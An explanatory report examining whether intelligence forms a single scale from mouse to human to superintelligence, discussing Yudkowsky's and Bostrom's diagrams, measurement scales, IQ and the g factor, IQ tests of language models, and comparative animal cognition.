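# Can Intelligence Be Measured on a Single Scale from Animals to Humans to Superintelligence?

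## What does the line from mouse to Einstein to superintelligence claim?

Writers on advanced AI often place animals, people and future machines on one line of increasing intelligence. A mouse is near the left end, followed by a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein close together, and far to the right a machine that surpasses them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew the best-known version. This report calls it the intelligence line. It presents intelligence as a scalar, a quantity that, like height, is given by one number, so that any two things that have it either have the same amount or one has more. Psychologists, students of animal behaviour, mathematicians and AI researchers have studied whether intelligence is a scalar, and they disagree. The question matters for AI because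 people use the line to forecast how soon machines will overtake humans, and by how much.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence seem to name places on the line. AGI is AI about as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good set a stricter standard with his "ultraintelligent machine", which can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Both Bostrom and Good compare the machine with humans activity by activity, without mentioning a score, so their definitions would make sense even if nobody could place minds on a single line.

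"Human-level AI" is a looser phrase that may mean a machine that matches a human at any price, or one that does so for a human's wage. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, part of an online series on Bostrom's work, points out that a microscope might already count as superhuman if the test is what a company will pay.

### The diagrams

Yudkowsky's May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* contains three diagrams of intelligence, each drawn as a horizontal line. The first shows what he takes to be the everyday scale, with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. He argues that people deal socially only with other people, so they meet no minds outside that range. His replacement puts mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein all near the left, and the line continues to the right with nothing marked on it. The other diagram spreads mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot, average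 human, college professor, transhuman and Einstein evenly along the line. Citing an observation by the researcher Carl Shulman, Yudkowsky attributes this view to some academics who discuss transhumanism, the technological enhancement of human beings, and he thinks it is a serious mistake.

At the 2006 Singularity Summit, a public meeting about the prospect of superintelligence, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the village idiot next to Einstein on the diagram and objected that "Einstein should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky's account of the exchange gives no reason for the objection. Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake and put it down to a cultural gap. He had known since the age of twelve about the idea of a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, and expected to find something like that on the right, though he conceded in the same essay that this was generalising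 from fiction. Another possible explanation is that the two men had different quantities in mind, since nothing on the diagram showed what distance along it measured.

Bostrom adopted the comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book (Brundage, 2015), reports his point that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom used the comparison partly to warn that people who regard a system as stupid may fail to notice how much it is improving, according to a contributor's summary in *Superintelligence 6*, a later session of the reading group.

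In a 2015 TED talk, Bostrom added a timeline to this picture. He said that after many years of hard work, AI may reach the level of a mouse, meaning that it can navigate a cluttered environment as well as a mouse can. In his account, AI takes many more years to reach the level of a chimpanzee, and more years still to reach that of the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later", it is beyond Ed Witten, the physicist who takes Einstein's place in this version. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published the passage.

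### Four claims in one picture

Anyone who draws the line and reads it as Bostrom did in the talk makes four claims at once:

1. Minds have an order: of any two, one is more intelligent or they are equal.
2. The human range, from village idiot to Einstein, is short compared with the gap between a mouse and a human.
3. There is a great deal of room above Einstein.
4. AI will cross the human range quickly.

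In his essay, Yudkowsky argues that the human range is short and that there is room above it. He takes the ordering for granted and gives no dates, though he expected AI to cross the human range quickly. In 2025 he conceded that he had underestimated how long this would take.

The claim that there is room above Einstein has the best support, and it hardly depends on the other claims. *Plenty of room above us*, a 2011 essay, gives the main reason. Human ability reflects accidents of biology, such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that can pass through a primate's birth canal, and there is no reason to expect a natural ceiling at that level. Yudkowsky adds that people, despite having trillions of synapses, need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, which suggests that evolution did not build the brain for abstract work. The AI researcher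 Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Brundage, hypothesized that exponentially growing complexity might one day block progress in AI research. Human intelligence may face the same limit, which could explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Even if this is true, computers as smart as humans would have quicker access to far more knowledge.

There could be plenty of room above Einstein even if the human range is very long. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with an invented "Zoological IQ" scale, on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The order is the same as Yudkowsky's, and scores can go above 200, but the human range covers 150 points, while the range from mouse to village idiot covers only 40. An AI project that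 took five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 points and kept gaining four points a year would need another 45 years to reach Einstein.

Alexander makes clear that he invented the numbers. A year earlier, in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), he had given the chimpanzee 30 and the village idiot 60, with a warning in capitals that IQ does not actually work like this. The numbers still help show a hidden premise, which is that AI moves along the axis at a fairly steady pace. A short human range leads to a quick crossing only if that is true, and nobody can judge whether it is without knowing what the axis measures.

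### What does the axis measure?

For Yudkowsky, the line measures similarity of brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he describes any genetic differences between them as "engine tweaks". He says a chimpanzee could not tell the two apart. He is surely right that two humans resemble each other more closely than either resembles a chimpanzee. But listing shared parts does not show how close two designs are, because a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Yudkowsky gives no way to measure the distance between designs, and crude physical proxies do not clearly support him. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. Chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. The spread among the men (450) is not far short of the gap between the smallest of their brains and the largest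 chimpanzee brain (550). Alexander rightly calls brain size a very weak proxy for intelligence.

Others read the axis as performance on tasks. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collects evidence that the human range is wide in this sense. A 1957 study by Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Both comparisons include only people good enough to be in the field, and for most tasks human performance extends down to complete inability. AI Impacts cautions that the differences may owe a good deal to learning or non-cognitive skills, and that no general measure of performance is meaningful across the space of possible minds.

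Yudkowsky responded to the performance reading in 2008, telling readers of the original post that he wanted to compare whatever generates accomplishments, not the accomplishments themselves. If one of two identical Einsteins were locked in an asylum, he would publish less physics with the same brain. One can also make the gap between Einstein and everyone else as large as one likes by choosing a task such as inventing general relativity. That is a fair complaint about any single task, but Yudkowsky still needs a way to measure whatever generates accomplishments without relying on the accomplishments.

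The axis may also stand for the effort needed to build a machine at each level, and forecasts depend on this reading. The argument that whoever can build a village idiot can soon build an Einstein, because the two are almost the same machine, assumes that similar brains take similar effort to build.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this inference with an analogy. Suppose a yard is full of rocket cars that look alike, but some do several hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slowest has a broken fuel tank, which can be fixed in an afternoon because almost all the design work for a fast car is already done. If you are building your own car without any of that design work, matching the slowest car's two miles an hour doesn't mean you will soon reach rocket speed. That may take another two centuries. Similarly, the cleverest humans may be better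 specimens of a design that all humans share. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability however hard the design was to improve. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet when AI became more capable than a dead brain, this was no sign that it would soon overtake living people.

So two minds can be close in design and far apart in performance, and neither distance determines how much work it takes to get a machine from one mind's level to the other's. Grace's argument removes one reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it does not show that the crossing must be slow. AI Impacts likewise concludes that variation among humans is little evidence about the pace of AI either way.

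### Orders and scales

AI Impacts mentions runners as a parallel. Their bodies have nearly the same design, but the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. The size of the human range depends on the event, even in running.

The line requires a total order, in which any two items are either equal or one ranks above the other. Comparing athletes across several abilities may not produce one. Suppose Ana runs 100 metres in 11 seconds and throws a javelin 50 metres, Ben takes 12 seconds and throws 40 metres, and Carla takes 13 seconds and throws 60 metres. One athlete dominates another if they are at least as good in every ability considered and better in at least one, so Ana dominates Ben. Neither Ana nor Carla dominates the other, because Ana runs faster and Carla throws farther. A ranking that leaves some pairs undecided is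 a partial order. A decathlon points table produces a total order, but only because somebody decided how many metres of javelin are worth a second of sprinting, and that decision determines whether Ana or Carla ranks higher.

Placing all minds on one line of intelligence requires a total order, meaning that any two minds can be compared. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't require one. His machine beats every human at every intellectual activity, so it ranks above them however the activities are weighted. The weights matter when a machine is better than humans at some activities and worse at others. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows a few such weaknesses, since it requires the machine to be better at "virtually all" activities, and the definition of AGI allows many more, since it requires only "most cognitive tasks".

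Even a total order of minds does not determine the distances between them on the line. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which shows who beat whom but not by how much. Times in seconds also show the margins, so they form at least an interval scale. Applying any strictly increasing function to ordinal scores loses no information, because the order stays the same. Interval scores allow only changes of the form *ax + b*, with *a* positive, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes preserve the ratio of one gap to another.

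The claim that the human range is short compared with the gap between a mouse and a human concerns the ratio of those two distances. We can apply two increasing functions to Alexander's invented scores, measuring the lower gap from the mouse to the village idiot.

| Scale | Mouse | Village idiot | Einstein | Human range divided by mouse–idiot gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's score, *x* | 10 | 50 | 200 | 3.75 |
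| log₁₀ *x* | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.30 | 0.86 |
| −1/*x* | −0.100 | −0.020 | −0.005 | 0.19 |

The order stays the same, but the human range shrinks from almost four times the lower gap to a fifth of it. Hofstadter could have drawn his version of the line from the top row, and Yudkowsky his from the bottom. Choosing between them requires a reason to think that equal steps on one of these scales are equal steps in intelligence.

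Alexander had the same problem with real figures. The encephalization quotient relates an animal's brain size to its body size, and is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human when measured as a ratio (a factor of five against a factor of three), but smaller when measured as a difference (2 against 5). Alexander admits not knowing which way to think about it.

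Computers also raise the question of units. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked whether one computer is twice as smart as another because it extracts twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by some constant because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. There is no obvious way to multiply the quality of thinking by ten.

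### Realism and pluralism

Researchers disagree, often without saying so, about whether anyone could ever supply the missing unit. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the two extremes intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism. Realists hold that a single universal computational process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover this process, and that researchers can rank systems by how well they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many such processes with no common measure, that each makes sense only in the setting in which it developed, and that comparing the intelligence of whole systems is impossible or meaningless.

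The desert ant is one test case. It crosses featureless ground and finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled. That method would work badly in a forest, where there are obstacles to avoid and landmarks to steer by. Pluralists infer that no navigator is best regardless of environment. Realists reply that ants and humans solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that human observers impose the description "path planning" on the ant afterwards.

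On the narrow question of ranking, realists seem to be right. Of two navigators released on the same ground, one gets home more often, however an observer describes the problem. But that result holds only for that ground. Desert and forest may give opposite rankings, and combining them requires deciding how much each counts, as with the sprint and the javelin. The ant example therefore supports only a partial order, in which some navigators can't be ranked against each other. That falls short of the single ranking realists want, though strict pluralists would reject even this much.

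Realism alone would not establish that intelligence falls on a single line. Oldenburg and colleagues note that a best possible way of turning computing resources into performance need not rank all systems linearly, since different systems may be optimal under different limits on resources. A ranking also doesn't require realism. Decathlon officials, for example, rank athletes without supposing that one bodily process underlies all ten events.

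Oldenburg and colleagues point out that pluralism has its own problem. If every cognitive strategy that keeps a species alive counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists ask instead about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents or how efficient it is in its environment.

Most positions lie between realism and strict pluralism. A researcher may believe in one universal process and still test each domain separately, because no universal measure is feasible yet. Another may believe in many kinds of intelligence and still try to break each into its component algorithms. Oldenburg and colleagues offer a rough test of where someone stands. A realist will say that X is more intelligent than Y, while a strict pluralist calls the comparison a category error. People in the middle say that X is more intelligent at task T.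 Many AI benchmarks also fall in the middle, with separate scores for law, medicine or mathematics. Their makers then combine these scores into one overall ranking, which requires choosing how much weight each score gets.

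## What does an IQ score measure, and can a mouse or a machine have one?

IQ is the best-known way of combining scores for separate mental abilities into one number. Legg (2008) notes in *Machine Super Intelligence* that a person's IQ is fairly stable over time and predicts performance in school and other mentally demanding work. Anyone who wants to put numbers on the intelligence line will probably think of IQ first, as Alexander did with his invented scale. But an IQ is a person's standing relative to other people, so it is hard to give one to a mouse or a machine.

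### From right answers to an IQ

The French psychologist Alfred Binet developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905. It had 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body and counting coins, and Binet compared each child's result with those of other children the same age. In 1912 William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's real age. Multiplying the result by 100 gives the IQ, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since given up mental age, which never made sense for adults.

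Test publishers now give the questions to a large sample of people, the reference population, and fit the results to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation that is usually 15. The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean. If *z* is the number of standard deviations by which someone stands above the mean, then

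IQ = 100 + 15*z*.

Someone who does better than 84 per cent of the sample has a *z* of 1 and an IQ of 115. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), which used the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), warns that the test's full-scale IQ reflects performance relative to people of the same age, "rather than absolute performance". A 25-year-old and a 75-year-old who both score 100 may have answered quite different numbers of questions correctly. If everyone's raw score doubled, the average IQ would return to 100 once the publishers tested a new sample.

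IQ is therefore a norm-referenced score, meaning that it gives a person's position within a population. The test ranks the people who take it, and their scores are then spaced to fit a bell curve. The difference between 100 and 115 is fifteen points, as is the difference between 130 and 145, but nobody has shown that these are equal steps in intelligence.

Extreme IQ scores have little meaning because too few people could reach them. An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the mean, which about one person in 740 reaches. An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above it, which about one person in 76 billion would reach. Only around eight billion people are alive, so no test publisher could find a sample that would give that score a meaning. Very low scores have the same problem. Alexander's invented score of 10 for a mouse is six standard deviations below the human mean, level with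 the lowest-scoring person in a billion.

Bostrom took this much further in *Superintelligence* by imagining an AI with an IQ of 6,455, about 424 standard deviations above the mean. On the bell curve, the share of people who score that high is one divided by a number with about 39,000 digits. His point, in a passage that MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes, is that the score would give us no idea what the AI could do. We would not even know whether it had as much general intelligence as a normal adult, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for solving typical test questions.

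*IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a 2003 program that scored above 100 on some IQ tests. The program was written for a third-year undergraduate project and had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It could continue number series such as 3, 6, 12, 24 and find a prefix or suffix that completed several words. For other kinds of question, it got the score expected from random guessing.

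### How g arises

IQ is interesting partly because people who do well on one kind of question tend to do better than others on the rest. Psychologists summarise these positive correlations with a general factor, *g*, which Charles Spearman introduced at the start of the twentieth century.

Suppose many people take four tests, in vocabulary, arithmetic, visual puzzles and memory for digits, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If we rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, the four tests have a total variance of 4.

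If we add up each person's four scores, the variance of the sum includes 1 for each test and twice the correlation for each of the six pairs, so it is 4 + 2 × 6 × 0.5 = 10. To compare this with a single test, we need weights whose squares add up to 1. A weight of ½ on every test does that, and it divides the variance by 4, giving 2.5. No other weights whose squares add up to 1 produce a larger variance, so this weighted sum is the first principal component, and 2.5 is its eigenvalue. It accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5 per cent, of the total variance. The other three components have a variance of 0.5 each and describe differences such as being better with words than with shapes.

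Psychologists often use a related method, factor analysis, which excludes what is unique to each test. For these four tests, it gives a factor that has a correlation of 0.71 with each test and accounts for half the variance in the scores.

When all the correlations are positive, the component with the largest variance must give every test a positive weight, whatever caused the correlations. If some weights were positive and others negative, each pair of tests with opposite signs would reduce the variance of the weighted sum. Making all the weights positive, without changing their sizes, would turn those reductions into additions and give a larger variance.

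The statistician Cosma Shalizi demonstrates this with simulations in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He had a computer generate random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and then scores for 1,000 imaginary people. A single factor described 56 per cent of the variance in the scores. When he dropped the test that fitted worst, as a test designer might, the share rose to 68 per cent. Over a thousand repetitions with five tests, a single factor described 47 per cent of the variance on average. He estimates that *g* usually describes about a third of the variance in real intelligence tests.

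Once we know that scores on mental tests correlate positively, finding a general factor adds no further evidence. But the positive correlations are themselves a discovery about people, because talent with words could have come at the expense of talent with numbers. *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* reports that the mathematical and verbal sections of the SAT, an American college admission test, correlate at 0.72. The essay compares IQ to a "football quotient". Two players with the same quotient might have different skills, but the quotient would still be a good guide to who plays well, and probably a decent one to who would do well at basketball.

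### Four explanations of the same correlations

Spearman attributed the correlations between tests to a single common cause, *g*, which he thought was some property of the brain that helps with every test. He thought each test also needs a skill of its own. In the example, a cause that correlates at 0.71 with each test would produce a correlation of 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5 between any two tests. If he was right, no correlation should be left once we allow for *g*. Spearman's own data came close to fitting this prediction, but larger data sets did not. Psychologists then added further factors below *g* for narrower groups of abilities.

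In the 1910s Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate without a common cause. Imagine 1,000 small mental processes, all independent and equally important, and let each test draw on 500 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 250 processes, so their correlation is about 250/500 = 0.5. These are the same correlations as before, and they give the same eigenvalue of 2.5, although each process contributes to only half of the tests on average.

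According to mutualism, the correlations arise during development because abilities that start out independent help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more words and gets more out of an arithmetic book, so the child's scores rise together over the years.

Process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's model, but holds that some processes matter more than others. Most tests require attention and the ability to keep a goal in mind, whether they use words or shapes. These processes act as a bottleneck, since someone who loses track of the question will get it wrong however large their vocabulary. On this theory, *g* summarises how far the tests depend on the same processes.

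The correlations alone cannot show which of these theories is right, but the theories have different implications for machines. If *g* has a single cause, engineers might build something similar and increase it. If it comes from a bottleneck in human attention, we have no reason to expect the same pattern in a machine without that bottleneck. If Thomson was right, a machine can have the processes for one test and lack those for the next, as the 960-line program did. Mutualism also gives no reason to expect a general factor in a system whose abilities did not develop together.

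### Testing outside the reference population

The general factor of intelligence, *g*, summarises differences between the members of a population, so anything that all the members share equally cannot show up in it. Nearly all humans can use language and follow an instruction, which mice cannot do, so *g* leaves out much of what separates people from mice. It therefore does not support the idea that intelligence is a linear scale running across species and on to machines. The writer Richard Hanania has suggested that public debates about *g* primed people to think of intelligence in this way.

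Researchers could norm a test on mice instead of humans. The average mouse would then have an IQ of 100, like the average human, but the equal scores would not mean that they were equally intelligent. Some animal species may also have a *g*, but finding one within a species would not put two species on the same scale.

For machines, there is no obvious population to compare scores against. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the notion of an average machine ridiculous, since a programmer can write a program with any computable behaviour, including one that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right. A task's relation to *g* in humans also doesn't carry over to machines. Completing a series is closely related to *g* in humans, yet simple programs do it well. People can read distorted letters with almost no thought, but the task was hard enough for the computers of 2012 that websites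 used it to keep them out.

Psychologists have a name for what is missing here. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to the same ability in the same way in every group compared. In a simple model, the expected score on an item is

score = *a* + *b* × ability,

where *a* shows how easy the item is for the group and *b* how much the ability affects the result. If *a* or *b* differs between groups, the same score can mean different things.

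One task on the Wechsler test is to repeat a string of digits backwards. A human has to hold the digits in mind while reordering them, and the test stops at eight digits because almost no one can reverse a longer string. An experimenter cannot explain the task to an ape and has to teach it by rewarding correct responses, for example with food. An ape that fails may have a poor memory, or it may never have learned what earns the reward. Legg points out that this difficulty affects animal tests generally and would also affect tests of machines that do not understand instructions. A conventional computer program stores the string exactly and reverses it with one command. Every program with that command gets full marks, so *b* is zero and we cannot infer anything about a program's other abilities from its score.

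Language models are more complicated, but they too differ from people in what is hard for them. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave models a multiple-choice version of the task with strings of up to 1,600 digits, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes. Human vocabulary tests get harder by using rarer words, but in the paper's vocabulary test, rare words were about as easy for the models as common ones. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since the models knew nearly all the words. Even so, an item that separates people of high and low ability may not separate models at all.

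### Pinker, Constantin and Aaronson

In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that superintelligence is not a coherent concept. Sarah Constantin saw a tension between this view and Pinker's defence of *g* in his own field. Aaronson summarises her argument in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. She argues that *g* accounts for a large part of the variation in human test scores and correlates with physical traits such as cortical thickness, so it may measure something that still makes sense well beyond the highest level yet seen in a human.

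Pinker replied that *g* is useful for studying differences between people but irrelevant to AI. He wrote that it is a statistical summary of the narrow range that humans occupy, like an overall rating of cars or a total score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may on average be better fencers too, but that doesn't explain how bodies work, and extrapolating the total to a "superathlete" is fantasy. If superintelligence meant a very high IQ, he argued, we would have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall digits far better than any person. He thought it made no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3 or of the Go program AlphaGo. Earlier in the exchange, he had argued that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, since a good basketball strategy under one set of rules can be a bad one under another.

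Constantin's suggestion works better for people than for machines. Suppose Thomson's model is right and each of his 1,000 processes works well in half of all people, independently of the others. The average person then has 500 good processes, with a standard deviation of about 16. Someone with all 1,000 would be almost 32 standard deviations above the mean. Nobody like that has ever lived, but we can describe such a person, so extrapolating *g* past the human record makes sense even without a common cause. However, the scale ends at 1,000 good processes, and a machine made of different processes can't be placed on it. The link with cortical thickness doesn't extend to machines either, since a computer has no cortex.

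Aaronson mentions that Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had discussed the question at length in his 2008 thesis. But Legg prefers an absolute measure for machines rather than extending IQ to them. He considers a score relative to a group problematic for machines because some could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the group would keep changing as technology advanced. He bases his argument that machines could surpass us on the brain's physical limits, without using *g*.

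Pinker is largely right about *g*, and his digit-recall example is hard to answer. But it does not follow that superintelligence corresponds to nothing real, as he also claims. One machine could outrun every athlete, another could outswim them, and engineers might one day combine the two, without needing a pentathlon points table. Pinker expected each ability to need its own engineering. He compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, noting that we have machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but that each uses a different technology. Driving was his main example of how hard even one task can be, and in 2022 he thought AI would take years, if not decades, to surpass humans at it. Fortune reported that by November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. "Decades" was too pessimistic, though the cars did need a great deal of engineering specific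 to driving.

Aaronson answered that people in the nineteenth century could have made the same complaint about computers, asking why anyone would expect a single device to play music, send messages and do difficult sums. A sceptic would have been right that each task was hard, but wrong to think the device incoherent. Pinker's counterexample was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s but which almost certainly will never exist, because it would be very hard to build and of doubtful benefit. Since there are examples on both sides, the analogy shows only that one device may cover many tasks. Separate evidence is needed to show whether AI abilities improve together, as a general factor in AI benchmarks would suggest.

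Aaronson also described a superintelligence as something that would be to the mathematician John von Neumann, in understanding and insight, what von Neumann was to an average person. This description relies on a single scale again, because the two gaps must be comparable in size, and IQ cannot show that they are. He does better when he asks what happens once devices can do everything important that we do, much better than we can. That question, like Good's definition, compares humans and machines one activity at a time.

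### IQ tests of language models

Researchers have given IQ tests to machines. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) turned questions from the WAIS into prompts for language models, but could not calculate a full-scale IQ for any of them because the adapted test did not measure processing speed, which the full score requires.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues reported the same gap in six models from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 150 for working memory and 50 for perceptual reasoning, which covers visual puzzles and patterns. The two scores average 100, the same as an average person's, but almost no person has such a profile. If the two scores correlate at 0.5 in humans, as in the example above, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 15. A 100-point gap in that direction is then as rare as an IQ of 200, about one person in 76 billion. A strong working memory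 is some evidence of good perceptual reasoning in a person, but it wasn't in GPT-4 Turbo.

The human test had become too easy in some areas, so the same researchers built a harder one, the AIQ Benchmark, with 428 questions in nine subtests. They gave it to six successive Gemini models. The table shows the percentage of questions that three of these models answered correctly on five of the subtests.

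| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing digits | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Algebra problems in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| The same algebra in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing visual patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from an image | 53 | 63 | 80 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models reason much better in language than in images, and they suspect a basic limit of the architecture. The middle column fits that view, but the last column fits it less well, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on both versions of the algebra. Scores for finding missing parts also improved, though more slowly. Each of these five subtests has only 18 to 49 questions, so modest differences could be due to chance. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference for the benchmark's norms, and they say the norms will need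 periodic updating. An AIQ is therefore another relative score, and its reference group changes with the technology, as Legg had foreseen.

Scores from online tests get more publicity. The website TrackingAI gives models the Mensa Norway test, a public test of visual patterns, and an unpublished test of its own. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. With a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 120 scores at least 136 and about one in seven at least 116. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that the highest score on the public test had reached 145 by April 2026.

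Part of o3's 20-point gap may come from its training data, because a public test and its answers can end up in the text a model learns from. The two tests may also simply differ in difficulty. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) argues that a high score does not show the same thing for a model that has in effect "seen the exam" as it does for a person taking it for the first time. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that the models could recall questions accurately, had learned how the scoring worked and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. These were not IQ tests, but published IQ questions are open to the same problem.

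New questions would remove a language model's advantage of having seen the answers, but not the difference in experience between the model and people. Vocabulary reasonably indicates learning ability among people with similar schooling, because those who know more words have usually learned faster. A language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read, so its vocabulary is weak evidence of how quickly it learns. Legg notes that standard IQ tests measure knowledge and one-off problem solving, and measure the ability to learn only indirectly. He describes an alternative, the dynamic test, in which an examiner gives feedback after each problem and observes how the subject adapts. Such tests are expensive and not yet well established even for people.

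The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that IQ performance correlates with wider ability in one species at best, so a high score does not show general intelligence in an AI. The scores still show how well a model does the tested tasks, and models have made real progress on pattern puzzles. Five of the six models from 2024 were at the bottom of the human range on the WAIS pattern puzzles, and by 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was solving 80 per cent of a set designed to be harder. Finding out whether the same model can run a laboratory or manage a company requires testing it on that work.

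## Can animal species be ranked by intelligence?

IQ cannot supply numbers for the part of the intelligence line that runs from mouse to chimpanzee to human. Researchers have instead compared species by giving many of them the same tasks, counting reports of clever behaviour in the wild, and measuring brains. These comparisons roughly rank the primates, with the great apes at the top, but the ranking becomes much less certain when birds, rodents or elephants are included.

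### A tree instead of a ladder

Aristotle arranged living things on a scale from lower to higher, the *scala naturae* or scale of nature. In 1969 the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell complained that their colleagues were still using it. Macphail (1987) summarises their argument in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. Living species are at the branch tips of an evolutionary tree, and no tip is higher than another. The ancestors of today's goldfish have been evolving for as long as the ancestors of today's rats, so goldfish do not represent an earlier stage in the evolution of rats. Comparing a fish, a turtle, a pigeon and a monkey therefore cannot reveal the stages by which intelligence evolved. M. E. Bitterman, one of the psychologists they criticised, had written of new kinds of behaviour that appear "as we ascend the phyletic scale". Marino (2024) argues that this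 phyletic scale is the scale of nature under a new name, and that it seems scientifically legitimate because it appears to describe evolutionary relationships.

Hodos and Campbell were right about evolution, but their argument doesn't rule out ranking species by intelligence. We can rank living species by weight or running speed without supposing that the heavy ones descended from the light ones. But evolution branches like a tree rather than climbing towards us, so we can't use such a climb as a reason to assume that a ranking by intelligence must exist.

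Some psychologists wanted to keep more of the old scale. Greenberg, in a reply to Campbell and Hodos, defended anagenesis, the idea that evolution brings improvement, and proposed a modified scale of nature made of levels of complexity. Macphail describes a case in which such levels would make sense, where intelligence always evolves by adding the same mental devices in the same sequence because each device depends on the ones before it. A species with five devices could then do everything that a species with three can do, and more, so all species would form a total order even though they sit on different evolutionary branches. If lineages can add devices in different sequences, two species may each have a device that the other lacks, and the order will be only partial. Experiments are needed to show whether lineages added devices in the same sequence.

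### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail surveyed the experiments on vertebrates in 1982 and concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated any difference in intelligence, of kind or of degree, between non-human vertebrate species. Monkeys solve laboratory problems that fish fail, but the fish may fail because they care less about the reward, see the stimuli less clearly or have trouble working the apparatus. Psychologists call such factors contextual variables. An experimenter can't make a goldfish exactly as hungry as a rat, because there is no common measure of hunger. The best available method is to repeat the experiment at many levels of hunger and see whether the fish always fails, but this takes so long that researchers have rarely done it.

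One of his examples concerns disappointment. In 1942 Leo Crespi trained rats to run along an alley for 256 food pellets, then cut the reward to 16. The rats slowed to below the speed of rats that had only ever received 16. In 1967 Lowes and Bitterman trained goldfish to swim for 40 worms, then cut the reward to four, and the fish did not slow down. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations and fish do not. But he later found that goldfish shown a horizontal line on red and a vertical line on green learned to associate each line with its colour. On his own theory, expectations consist of such associations between stimuli. Rats were also less consistent than they had seemed. When experimenters switched them from a strong sugar solution to a weak one in a runway, they did not drop below the speed of rats that had always had the weak one.

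Macphail made an exception for humans, whose superiority he attributed to an inborn device for acquiring language. If he was right, the part of the intelligence scale from animals to humans has only two positions, one for humans and one shared by the mouse, the chimpanzee and the goldfish.

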